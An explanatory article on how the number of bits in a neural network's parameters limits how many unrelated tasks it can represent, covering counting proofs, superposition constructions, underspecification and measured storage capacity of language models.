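# Whether a model's parameter bits limit how many tasks it can represent, and what this means for underspecification

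## Parameters, bits, tasks and underspecification

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. What it computes depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using examples. The list has a finite length and the computer stores each number to a finite precision, so the parameters of a trained network take up a finite number of bits.

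A finite file cannot specify an unlimited amount of unrelated behaviour. If a single network has to translate Finnish, play chess and recite a telephone directory, the information for all three has to fit into the same file. Even so, large networks often have far more parameters than they need to fit their training examples, and they can fit those examples in many ways. Some of the resulting models give identical answers on every possible input, while others differ on some inputs. *Underspecification* is the condition in which training can return many models that score equally well on fresh examples of the kind they were trained on but behave differently elsewhere.

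A network can have too few parameter bits to represent some sets of tasks and still be underspecified by its training data. The number of bits limits which functions the network can compute, and the training data determine, often only partly, which of those functions it does compute.

### From parameters to bits

Most parameters are weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes of the network. A typical neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (its bias, which is also a parameter) and passes the total through a simple fixed function. One common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

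A bit is a single choice between 0 and 1, and a string of *n* bits can take 2^*n* different values. Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter. BF16, a widely used format, uses 16 bits, which allows 65,536 different settings per parameter. *ProQuant* (2026), a paper on shrinking models, starts from this format when calculating model sizes. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters is therefore a string of 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. The number of parameters multiplied by the bits per parameter is the upper limit on the model's *bit budget*, the information that its parameters can carry.

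The number of parameters alone does not fix the budget. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, mention a model with 8 billion parameters that takes up about 32 gigabytes, which is 32 bits for each parameter. OpenAI went the other way with its larger gpt-oss model. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that model has 116.8 billion parameters, over 90% of them at 4.25 bits each, and the whole file takes 60.8 gibibytes. That comes to roughly 520 billion bits, or 4.5 per parameter, where 16-bit storage would have needed almost 1.9 trillion. (Fractions of a bit arise because neighbouring weights share a scaling factor. In *ProQuant*, for instance, each group of 128 weights shares two 16-bit numbers, which adds a quarter of a bit to each weight.)

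A model's file size is only an upper limit on how much information it can store, since training may be unable to use every bit. *Capacity* is how many of those bits training can use, measured as the most information about its training data that a model has been found to hold. Morris and colleagues estimate it at a few bits per parameter for GPT-style language models.

### Training and testing

Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors on a set of examples. The examples come from a *training distribution*, which yields some inputs often, some rarely and some never. Developers normally set aside some of the data they collect and don't train on it. These *held-out data* come from the same distribution, so a good score on them is evidence about future inputs from that distribution. The score is evidence about inputs from elsewhere only if there are separate reasons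 to think that the two behave alike.

Large language models are usually trained in more than one stage. Pre-training uses a very large body of text, and *fine-tuning* then trains the model on additional data to adapt it to a particular use. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values in the model's file without making the file longer, so whatever the model gains has to fit into the same number of bits.

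*Generalisation* means good performance on new inputs. The term is ambiguous because these inputs may come from the training distribution or a different one, and a model that does well on the first may not do well on the second. *Memorisation* is the information a model holds about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern explains. A correct answer alone is not enough to tell whether a model generalised or memorised. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training example that asks for 2^100 and supplies the 31-digit result. If a model later prints the right digits, this counts as memorisation only if it stored them, rather than calculating them as it would any other power of two.

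### What a task is, and how long

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a *task* as a distribution of inputs together with a rule for scoring outputs. In the paper's running example, the inputs are school arithmetic word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A program's score on the task is its average score over the distribution.

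Many functions can solve the same task in this sense, because a task constrains outputs only on inputs from its distribution. A function fixes one output for every input, including inputs that never occur, so two functions can solve the same task and still differ outside its distribution. If 90% is a good enough score, they can also differ within the distribution, because each can make some errors.

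To work out how many of a model's parameter bits a task uses, we need to measure the task in bits too. The *description length* of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in a fixed code. The simplest code is a numbered list. The course text *Theory of Deep Learning* notes that the index of one item among N takes about log N bits (base 2). For example, 10 bits pick out one item among 1,024. Codes that exploit patterns can give shorter descriptions. A short program can produce a million digits that repeat "01", but a million digits from fair coin tosses almost certainly need about a million bits in any code.

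Vergara-Browne and colleagues apply the same idea to tasks. *Task complexity* is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a stated score δ on a task T:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

*Conditional task complexity*, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the length of the shortest such program when it can use a given model's weights θ without counting them toward its length. A program that solves arithmetic problems from scratch has to handle English sentences, plan the steps and do the sums, so it is presumably very long. A program that can use a trained language model may be short, because the model can already do most of these things. The difference between the two lengths is the amount of information the model contains about the task.

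No procedure can compute these quantities in general. Researchers can only search for short programs that reach the required score, and the length of each one they find is an upper bound on the true complexity. The choice of programming language also changes the result, but only by a constant that does not depend on the task. Researchers can still use the definitions to call two tasks unrelated, for the purpose of counting bits, when a solution to one does not shorten the program for the other.

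### Two senses of "how many tasks"

Suppose a task consists of ten yes/no questions whose correct answers follow no pattern. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible answer keys, so specifying one takes 10 bits. How many such tasks can a 100-bit file hold?

If someone loads a new file for each task, a network with B parameter bits can represent up to 2^B different functions, one for each possible value of the bits. With 100 bits, that is about 10^30 functions, so the file has ample room for any one of the 1,024 keys. But if one file has to hold several keys at once, so that the network can answer any of the questions without changing its parameters, the keys have to share the 100 bits. Ten unrelated keys use all of them, and a counting argument proves that no encoding can reliably fit an eleventh.

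The gap is even wider with 112 billion bits. The parameters can select any one of up to 2^112,000,000,000 functions, but they can hold at most 14,000 unrelated tasks at once if each task needs a megabyte (8 million bits), even if training could use every bit. Claims that a network can learn "any" task usually rest on the larger number, but the smaller one matters for a general-purpose model because it has to do everything with one set of weights.

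Both senses appear in the work of Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. (Superposition is the use of overlapping sets of neurons to represent or compute more things than there are neurons.) They describe a single fixed architecture T that receives a parameter string P(F) and an input u, and computes whichever function F the string selects:

$$T(P(F), u) = F(u)$$

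That involves selecting one function at a time. But each function they study is a bundle of smaller ones that the network has to compute in parallel, such as several ANDs, each of which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1.

The bundles show how the two senses are related. Four input variables form six pairs, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 possible bundles of two different ANDs in a given order, and specifying one takes just under 5 bits. Representing two ANDs at once therefore means selecting from 30 possibilities instead of 6, and the number of possibilities grows quickly with the size of the bundle. The bits are needed to specify which bundle the network computes, not for the number of outputs as such. A network that always computes all six ANDs in the same order needs no bits for this, and its designer could build the computation into the architecture. *Feature Superposition in Neural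 Networks* (2026), a survey that restates the result, also distinguishes a fixed computation over all pairs from an arbitrary bundle that the parameters have to specify. A limit derived for arbitrary bundles does not automatically apply to tasks that share a lot of structure.

### More parameters than the data require

A network is *overparameterised* when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly. For example, suppose a model computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a correct output of 2. Infinitely many pairs of weights fit this example exactly, including (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), because the weights only have to add up to 2. On a new input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, those three pairs produce 2, 0 and 1.

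The example doesn't favour any of these answers, so the choice depends on the training procedure's *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well. The idea goes back to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts his argument that consistency with the training examples is never enough to choose among the possible generalisations. A preference for small weights is one such bias. Among all the pairs of weights that add up to 2, it selects (1, 1), which has the lowest sum of squares.

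Designers can build in a preference of this kind by adding a penalty on large weights. In deep learning, much of the bias is implicit, meaning that nobody designed the learning algorithm to have it (*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, 2026). It matters which solutions this bias favours. According to the review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), most solutions that fit the training data of an overparameterised network generalise poorly, but the usual training methods tend to find ones that generalise well.

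Whether a large model is overparameterised depends on the data as much as on the model. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly 2,000 for every parameter. If its developers then fine-tune all of its weights on a thousand examples, the parameters far outnumber the tokens in the fine-tuning data.

### Redundant weights and competing solutions

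"The network can fit the data in many ways" covers two quite different situations.

*Redundant weights* are different parameter settings that compute the same function. Take a network with one input *x* and two hidden neurons, which are neurons that sit between the input and the output:

$$f(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1) + 5\,\text{ReLU}(2x)$$

For *x* = 2 the neurons contribute 3 and 20, so the output is 23. Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, reorders the numbers in the file but leaves the function the same for every *x*, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. Doubling the weight into a ReLU neuron and halving the weight out of it also leaves the function unchanged. For example, 5 ReLU(2*x*) equals 2.5 ReLU(4*x*). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many changes of this sort.

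2^B is only an upper limit on the number of functions that B bits can select, partly because many different files compute the same function. Reordering a layer's neurons, for example, changes the file but not the function, though this redundancy uses few bits. A hidden layer of 1,000 distinct neurons has 1,000! (1,000 factorial) orderings, or about 2^8,530, so about 8,530 bits record an order that has no effect. If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, its 2 million weights take up 32 million bits at 16 bits each.

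*Competing solutions* are functions that perform equally well on the training distribution but differ on other inputs. Suppose every training image shows either a red square, labelled A, or a blue circle, labelled B. One classifier uses shape and another uses colour. Both label every training image correctly, and every held-out image too, because the held-out images are also red squares and blue circles. But the shape classifier labels a blue square A, while the colour classifier labels it B.

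This case matches the two-weight model, with shape as $x_1$ and colour as $x_2$. More examples from the training distribution would distinguish the shape rule from the colour rule if the two inputs sometimes differed there, but not if they always matched. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar case with pictures of stars and moons, where rules based on shape, number of white pixels or position all pass the ordinary test. People expect the shape rule, but the pictures do not show that it is the intended one.

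Underspecification matters for a model's behaviour only when solutions with the same held-out score compute different functions. Swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the function, so users couldn't tell the two models apart. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, informally give "different weight configurations" as an example of the many ways to reach the same held-out score, which would include such a swap. Their formal definition counts predictors, meaning functions from inputs to labels, so it excludes the swap. In the deep-learning systems they tested, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, such as the starting weights) was enough to produce models that behaved differently on inputs unlike the training data.

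## How many separate tasks a fixed number of bits can hold

An eleventh unrelated answer key doesn't fit into a 100-bit file because the file has too few possible settings. Adler and Shavit prove this kind of limit for the fixed architecture T introduced earlier, which they call a *parameter driven algorithm*. T can be a network of any depth with any type of neuron, or something other than a network. It doesn't have to be a function that a computer could calculate. The proof doesn't depend on how T is trained, so a better training method can't get around the limit.

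### The counting proof

Suppose T can compute every function in a class of N different functions, given the right parameter string for each. For simplicity, let N be 2^*k*, so that each function can stand for one message of *k* bits. Alice and Bob both know T and the class of functions, and they know which message each function stands for. Alice wants to send Bob a message.

1. Alice looks up the function F that stands for her message.
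2. She sends Bob the parameter string P(F) and nothing else.
3. Bob runs T with that string on every possible input and writes down the outputs.
4. No two functions in the class have the same outputs on every input, so Bob's table matches exactly one of them. He looks up its message.

Bob now has all *k* bits, and the parameter string is the only thing he received. Two different functions therefore can't share a string, or Bob couldn't tell which message Alice meant. A model file of B bits has 2^B possible settings, so

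$$B \ge \log_2 N$$

Adler and Shavit let the string's length vary between functions, so some functions can have short strings. But fewer than 2^(*k*−10) strings are shorter than *k* − 10 bits, so fewer than one function in 1,024 can save more than 10 bits.

The bound extends to several tasks at once because the numbers of possibilities multiply, so their logarithms add. Eleven unrelated ten-question keys have 1,024^11, or 2^110, possible combinations, and a 100-bit file can represent at most one in 1,024 of them. If the eleventh key were always a copy of the first, there would be only 2^100 combinations, and the file could represent any of them.

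For a larger example, suppose a network has to match each of 1,000 inputs with a different one of 1,000 outputs. There are 1,000! such matchings, called permutations, so specifying an arbitrary one takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. At 16 bits per parameter, that is at least 534 parameters. A plain table with a 10-bit number for each output would take 10,000 bits, because its format also allows outputs to repeat. Some permutations have very short descriptions, such as "reverse the list", but a network architecture that must be able to represent any permutation still needs the full 8,530 bits.

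### What changes when the network can make errors

Real networks make mistakes. If the mistakes are random and T is right more than half the time on every input, Bob can run each input many times and take the most common answer, so the bound stays the same.

Mistakes that T makes every time are harder to handle. If all the functions in a class agree on every input except one, T can always give the same answer on that input and be right everywhere else. It then needs no parameters to cover the whole class, and its error rate is tiny.

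Adler and Shavit therefore count only functions that differ from each other on many inputs. If T can be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, they choose a set of functions in which any two differ on more than 2ε of the inputs. Bob's table then differs from the correct function on at most ε of the inputs and from every other function in the set on more than ε. He recovers the message by picking the closest function, as in decoding an error-correcting code.

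With 1,000 inputs and a 5% error rate, any two permutations in the set have to differ on more than 100 inputs. We can build such a set by picking any permutation, discarding all those that differ from it on 100 inputs or fewer, and repeating with what is left. This produces at least 900! permutations, so the network still needs at least log₂(900!), or about 7,540 bits, which is at most 12% fewer than it would need if no errors were allowed.

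Adler and Shavit apply the same method to bundles of ANDs. They show that computing *m′* ANDs takes a number of bits that grows at least as fast as *m′* log *m′*. Much of this can come from the order of the outputs. For example, 1,000 input variables form 499,500 pairs, each with its own AND. Specifying an arbitrary set of 10,000 of these ANDs takes about 189,000 bits if their order matters, but only about 71,000 if it doesn't. For unordered ANDs with some errors allowed, they prove only that the number of bits has to grow in proportion to the number of ANDs. They acknowledge that the *m′* log *m′* result may overstate the limit for tasks where order is irrelevant.

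The proof doesn't yet establish how many parameter bits a language model needs. Adler and Shavit suggest estimating this by imagining the same architecture trained on different shuffles of a text's words. If every substantially different shuffle led to a substantially different model, a text of *r* words would need on the order of *r* log *r* parameter bits. They do not prove that shuffles have this effect.

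### Why the limit applies to bits and not to parameters

A model with a single parameter can fit any list of yes/no labels, as long as the parameter has unlimited precision. Let the model output 1 if

$$\sin(2\pi\theta x) < 0$$

and 0 otherwise, where θ is the only parameter. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and their labels are 1, 0, 1 and 1. To find θ, write the labels after a binary point and add a final 1. The result is 0.10111 in binary, or 0.71875 in decimal.

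This works because doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, and the sine ignores whole turns. Each doubling of *x* therefore brings the next label to the front. If the leading digit is 1, the angle is in the second half of the turn, where the sine is negative. For the four inputs, θ*x* is 0.71875, 1.4375, 2.875 and 5.75. Without the whole turns, these are 0.71875, 0.4375, 0.875 and 0.75 of a turn, so the outputs are 1, 0, 1 and 1. (The extra digit keeps the angle away from the points where the sine is exactly zero.)

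The same model can fit a million labels, but θ then needs a million and one binary digits. It can also encode more complicated outputs, because any finite dataset can be written as a string of bits. The model has one parameter in every case, so what can limit how much it holds is the number of bits in that parameter. A 16-bit θ has 65,536 settings, so it can select among at most 65,536 different lists of labels.

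Networks can also use fewer parameters if each one holds more bits. Adler and Shavit cite earlier results in which a network memorises Q arbitrary input-output pairs with only about √Q parameters, under certain assumptions and ignoring logarithmic factors. The parameters still need about Q bits in total, so a million pairs would take about 1,000 parameters with about 1,000 bits each. Practical formats give every parameter a small fixed number of bits, so the parameter count is a reasonable guide to the total number of bits available, even though training uses only some of them.

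### Storing features and computing with them

Networks can store far more features than they have neurons. This is called superposition, and it can seem to get around the limit. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network detects, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. The network can represent it as a direction, a pattern of activity across the neurons in a layer. In a layer of *n* neurons, at most *n* directions can be at exact right angles to each other. If the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees, the number of directions can grow exponentially with *n*, so *m* features can fit into a number of neurons that grows only as log *m*.

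The cost is interference. Suppose two neurons store three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, reading it gives 1, but reading either of the others gives −1/2 instead of 0. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, state the minimum for any arrangement in which a linear formula reads out the features. If F features share *d* neurons, the mean squared interference between them is at least

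$$\frac{F-d}{d(F-1)}$$

This is 1/4 for three features in two neurons, which is the square of the −1/2. When there are far more features than neurons, the minimum is close to 1/*d* and hardly rises as more features are added. With 10,000 neurons, the typical interference between two features can be as low as about 0.01. That does little harm if five features are active, but it adds up if thousands are. Superposition therefore depends on *sparsity*, meaning only a few features are active for any one input.

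Exponential storage doesn't conflict with the counting proof because a layer's activity only has to indicate which features are currently active. If five out of a million are active, this takes about 93 bits. Computing with the features also requires information about which of them combine to produce which outputs, and the weights have to hold that information for every feature, whether or not it is active.

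A layer that connects *n* neurons to *n* others has *n*² weights. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the bound on ANDs limits the layer to computing O(*n*²/log *n*) output features, which means the number grows no faster than *n*²/log *n*, up to a constant factor. Adler and Shavit describe this as the first proof that the number of features computed in superposition can't grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

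Even for storage, training doesn't always find a good arrangement. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks under different conditions. Networks trained to minimise the squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, even with the best linear readout. For these networks, no linear rule could guarantee recovering every feature when more than one was active. Networks trained on the fourth power of the error came within a fraction of a percent of the minimum interference, and in the widest ones recovery was guaranteed for up to ten active features. These guarantees cover the worst case, so recovery may often work with more active features.

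### Designs that come close to the limit

Adler and Shavit also design a network that nearly reaches the lower bound on bits, for ANDs and for permutations. The bound alone doesn't show that any network can get near it.

Each input feature first gets a small random set of neurons, which all switch on when the feature is active. To read a feature, the next layer averages over its set. The average is about 1 if the feature is active. If the feature is inactive, the average is close to 0 because its set overlaps only slightly with those of the active features. The network can then remove the remaining error by treating everything below 1/2 as 0.

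Each AND also gets its own random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. Every neuron in this set adds the AND's two inputs and subtracts 1, so the total is 1 if both inputs are active, 0 if only one is, and −1 if neither is. The ReLU turns −1 into 0, which leaves the correct answer plus some noise from overlapping channels. The network averages again to reduce the noise, then encodes the answers in superposition for the next layer. No layer has one neuron per feature, because the designer multiplies the large matrices together in advance and keeps only the small products.

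Output channels work poorly for an input that is used in very many ANDs, because it would disturb too many channels, so Adler and Shavit wire these inputs differently. The full design needs O(√*m′* log *m′*) neurons for *m′* ANDs, compared with a lower bound on the order of √(*m′* log *m′*). For a million ANDs, with constant factors set to 1, this is about 20,000 neurons against a minimum of about 4,500, while using one neuron per AND would take a million.

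The constants in a real network could be much larger. The basic design also allows only two active inputs at a time, and the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the number of active inputs allowed.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a single layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. If the inputs are not in superposition, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log *m*, where *m* is the number of inputs. This is below Adler and Shavit's limit, but the limit doesn't apply here because "every pair" is a fixed list that takes no bits to specify, and because Hänni and colleagues don't count the separate readout weights that extract each answer.

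Hänni and colleagues' networks for arbitrary logic circuits are larger. Ignoring logarithms and constants, a layer with *d* neurons can emulate about *d*^1.5 logic gates, provided that few of the gates output 1 at any time. With 10,000 neurons, this is a million gates per layer, compared with 100 million for Adler and Shavit's design, which scales as *d*². Both designs have to repeatedly remove the noise that the network's own computation creates. Hänni and colleagues put an error-correction layer after each layer that computes, because otherwise small errors could grow exponentially with depth.

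Hänni and colleagues also prove that a linear formula can read out the AND of every pair of inputs, with little error, from a wide enough layer with random weights. This suggests that training might find such solutions easily. It also means that researchers can sometimes read a feature from a network that doesn't use it.

### Packing many small networks into one

In 2024, Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* extended the approach from logic gates, which are very small tasks, to whole neural networks. It described a way to combine many small networks, each with its own unrelated task, into one large network that gives approximately the right output for each task. The number of small networks that fit grows with the number of weights in the large one. If each small network had its own dedicated neurons, that number would grow only with the number of neurons.

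The calculation contained an error. A reader pointed out that the noise estimate was right for one layer, but that the noise then compounded too quickly from layer to layer. In August 2025, Apollo Research added a note acknowledging that some of the mathematics was wrong, said this changed the main conclusions very little, and linked to a corrected version.

The corrected construction has four quantities:

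- T is the number of small circuits.
- *d* is the number of neurons in each layer of a small circuit.
- D is the number of neurons in each layer of the large network.
- *z* is the number of circuits that are active for any one input.

Dedicated neurons would allow D/*d* circuits, so superposition is useful only if T is larger than this.

The first step is the embedding, which determines where each small circuit goes in the large network. The designer divides each layer of the large network into *d* groups. The first neuron of every small circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second, and so on. This prevents neurons of the same circuit from overlapping, which matters because they are often active together.

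The second step adds redundancy. Within its group, each small neuron is copied onto S different large neurons, and the network reads its value by averaging the copies. The designer chooses the copies so that any two circuits share at most one large neuron in each group. If another circuit interferes with one of six copies, the average contains only a sixth of that interference. The designer also reshuffles the positions at each layer so that circuits that overlap in one layer are unlikely to overlap in the next.

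In layer 1, the only error comes from these overlaps. Signals from the active circuits leak into inactive ones, and the typical error is about √(*zd*/D) of the signal. The larger problem starts in layer 2. An inactive circuit has no activity of its own, but its weights are still part of the large network's weights. They process the leaked signal and pass some of it back to the active circuits as noise. Any of the T circuits can contribute to this, so the typical error in an active circuit at layer *l* is about

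$$\sqrt{(l-1)\,\frac{zTd^2}{D^2}}$$

times the signal. The noise would grow much faster without the ReLUs. An inactive circuit's neurons sit in the flat part of the ReLU, so a small disturbance leaves their output at zero. Noise can then pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using.

To keep the error small for every circuit and every input, and not just on average, the construction needs *z*² log(T) T*d*²/D² to be small. Ignoring the logarithm, this limits the number of circuits to about

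$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2d^2}$$

Suppose the large network has 10,000 neurons per layer, each small circuit has 10, and five circuits are active at a time. The formula gives 10,000² / (5² × 10²), or 40,000 circuits. If each circuit had its own neurons, the network could hold only 1,000. Each small circuit has 100 weights per layer, so 40,000 circuits have 4 million weights per layer. That is 4% of the large network's 100 million, well within what its parameters could specify.

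The figure of 40,000 is optimistic, because the logarithm is not negligible at this size. With T = 40,000, the typical error in layer 2 is about 45% of the signal. Each small neuron can also have at most five copies, because each group of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs and no two circuits can use the same pair. With so few copies, an inactive circuit that overlaps with all five active circuits could receive interference as strong as a real signal. Putting the natural logarithm back and setting the whole expression to 1 gives about 4,700 circuits, which is still nearly five times the 1,000 that dedicated neurons allow. The typical layer-2 error then drops to 15%, and up to 15 copies could fit.

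### How the assumptions hold up in tests

The construction works only if few circuits are active at once, small amounts of noise don't affect inactive circuits, and the weights of different circuits are unrelated. Researchers later checked it by setting a network's weights by hand. Each small circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, once per layer, but only if a switch was on.

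Two of the assumptions caused problems immediately. An ordinary rotation isn't robust to noise, because it changes the direction of an error without shrinking it. So the researchers added the switch, which took up two of each circuit's four neurons. The circuits' weights were also related, because all the circuits did the same kind of thing, and the researchers had to handle the average of the weights separately.

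They fitted 557 circuits into a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, where dedicated neurons would have allowed 250. With up to three circuits active, the average circuit did better than a trivial guess for the first three of five rotations. Some circuits failed sooner. All 557 worked for two rotations with one circuit active, but for only one rotation with two active. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation. The simple formula would have allowed nearly 7,000 circuits with three active.

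The measured errors matched the theory as long as they were small. Beyond a certain point, noise switched on neurons that should have stayed off, and these neurons added more noise, which switched on others. The theory worked when T*d*²/D² was below about 0.004. For this network, that limit allows 250 circuits, the same number as dedicated neurons would. If the same threshold applied to the example with 10,000 neurons, it would allow about 4,000 circuits, so larger networks may benefit more. The hand-coded network had no layers that only clean up errors, and adding them might have helped.

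In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. A typical network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. The theoretical designs connect each neuron to only a few inputs, but the trained networks connected every neuron to every input and every output.

In the trained networks, each weight took one of roughly two values, such as 0.1 and −0.25, in an apparently random pattern. For any pair of inputs, some neurons have the positive weight for both, some have the negative weight for both, and the rest have one of each. The output layer computes the AND by adding the activity of the neurons whose two weights match and subtracting the activity of those whose weights differ, after scaling each group for its size. The other inputs add noise, which mostly averages out. Newgas found this solution for almost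 every number of neurons he tried, even when there were enough neurons to give each AND its own. The solution stopped working when about ten or more inputs were active.

This is good evidence that training can find solutions other than the theoretical ones. It doesn't test the bit limit, because Newgas restricted only the neurons and gave the output layer plenty of parameters. The inputs weren't in superposition, and the network had only one layer of computation, so the noise that appears from layer 2 onward never arose. In preliminary experiments with other one-layer toy models, circuits spread over many neurons when the inputs were clean but used only a few when the inputs were noisy. Deeper networks may therefore look more like the theoretical designs. Adler and Shavit also report that later work found their output channels in small networks trained normally.

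In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied interference directly in trained toy models. In one experiment, they trained two networks from different random starting points to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. The useful connections were strong in both networks. The connections that came from overlapping features differed between the two, as one would expect of noise.

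They also doubt that the weights of packed circuits simply add up, as they do in Apollo Research's construction. Suppose two features both have to be multiplied by 2. If a network stores them in opposite directions along one dimension, a single weight can multiply both. The counting proof allows this, because two circuits that do the same thing take few extra bits to specify. Olah and colleagues present these results as an informal note and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

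Nobody has shown that large language models come close to one circuit per few weights. Apollo Research warns that real networks probably don't work exactly like its construction, and that real data may not have the kind of sparsity that would favour it. Hänni and colleagues also consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of features in real networks is sparse. In early, unpublished attempts to split the weights of GPT-2 Small, an older language model, into independent components, researchers rarely found more components than a layer has neurons. One possible reason is that many of a language model's abilities are not independent, so one circuit can serve several of them.

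## How many bits a parameter stores in practice

To find out how many of a network's parameter bits training can use, researchers train networks on random data and measure how much of it they retain.

The classical results concern a single neuron. Suppose a neuron with *n* weights has to sort N points into two classes, and a coin toss decides the class of each point. The neuron can only separate the classes with a flat boundary, so some labellings are impossible for it. In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the possible ones. If the points have no special alignment and the boundary passes through the origin, the neuron can produce

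$$2\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

of the 2^N labellings. This is exactly half of them when N = 2*n*, and the change around that point is abrupt. With 1,000 weights, a neuron can almost certainly fit 1,800 random labels and has an even chance with 2,000. With 2,200, its chance is about 1 in 100,000. Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit of two random patterns per weight in 1988, using methods from statistical physics. Morris and colleagues cite both results for a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, since each label is one bit.

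The limit holds even if the weights have unlimited precision. It comes from the flat boundary, which the one-parameter sine model doesn't have. It concerns only whether suitable weights exist, not whether training would find them.

### Facts in synthetic biographies

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured the capacity of language models using short English biographies of invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Because these facts were random, no model could guess them, and the number of bits in them is easy to calculate. Choosing one of 200 birth cities takes 7.6 bits, and all of a person's attributes together take about 47.6. Learning which people exist adds about 4 bits per person, given 10 million people and 160 million possible names. The whole dataset therefore contains roughly 516 million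 bits.

Trained models get some facts wrong or are unsure of them, so Allen-Zhu and Li convert the probabilities that a model assigns into bits. A model that gives the correct birth city a probability of 1 holds all 7.6 bits. If the probability is 1/4, the model is 2 bits short, because identifying the city would take 2 more bits. Adding this up over all the facts gives the number of bits per parameter:

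$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - L_{\text{names}} - L_{\text{attributes}}\right)$$

Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names, S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and P the number of parameters. The two L terms are the model's average losses per person, in bits, on names and on attributes. The loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer.

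Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small terms, a model with these losses needs at least this many bits in its parameters. This extends the counting proof to answers that are only partly right. The bound holds only on average over random datasets, because a designer could build any particular dataset into the architecture.

The experiments used models based on GPT-2, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, trained on facts about up to 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times during training (1,000 "exposures"), usually in different wording. The best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none stored more than 2.3. When the data contained at most 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it. With only 100 exposures per fact, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

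At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The comparison is rough because they estimated how many words these sources contain, but not how many bits of knowledge.

The models could also use most of what they stored. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them to answer questions about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. Only models at the limit of their capacity were noticeably less accurate than when completing the original biographies, by a factor of 1.2. The wording of the biographies had to vary for this to work. When each biography had a single fixed text, models stored almost as many bits but could answer almost no questions.

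### Rounding, experts and junk data

Quantisation rounds a model's weights to a coarser format. Allen-Zhu and Li took trained models with 16-bit weights and rounded them to 8 bits (int8), which leaves 256 possible values per weight. The models lost negligible knowledge, even when they already held 2 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit weight could still hold 2 bits of knowledge, so this loss comes from the rounding method and not from the counting limit. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that quantising during training may preserve more.

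They also tested *mixture-of-experts* models, which have many alternative versions of some layers, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. With 32 experts, a model used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Its capacity per parameter, counting all of them, was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times lower after 100. Storage therefore depends much more on the total number of parameters than on the number in use at any moment. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a paper on heavily quantised small models, uses these results to argue that stored capacity may matter more for knowledge than active computation.

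Real training data also contain many facts that are not worth storing. To imitate this, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk. The junk described 100 million other people, who each appeared too rarely for the models to learn much about them. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, capacity for the useful facts was 20 times lower than without junk. With 1,000 exposures, it was still 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. The junk slowed the learning of useful facts. It can't have used up the models' capacity, because they learned almost none of it. Junk that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people didn't reduce capacity for the useful facts.

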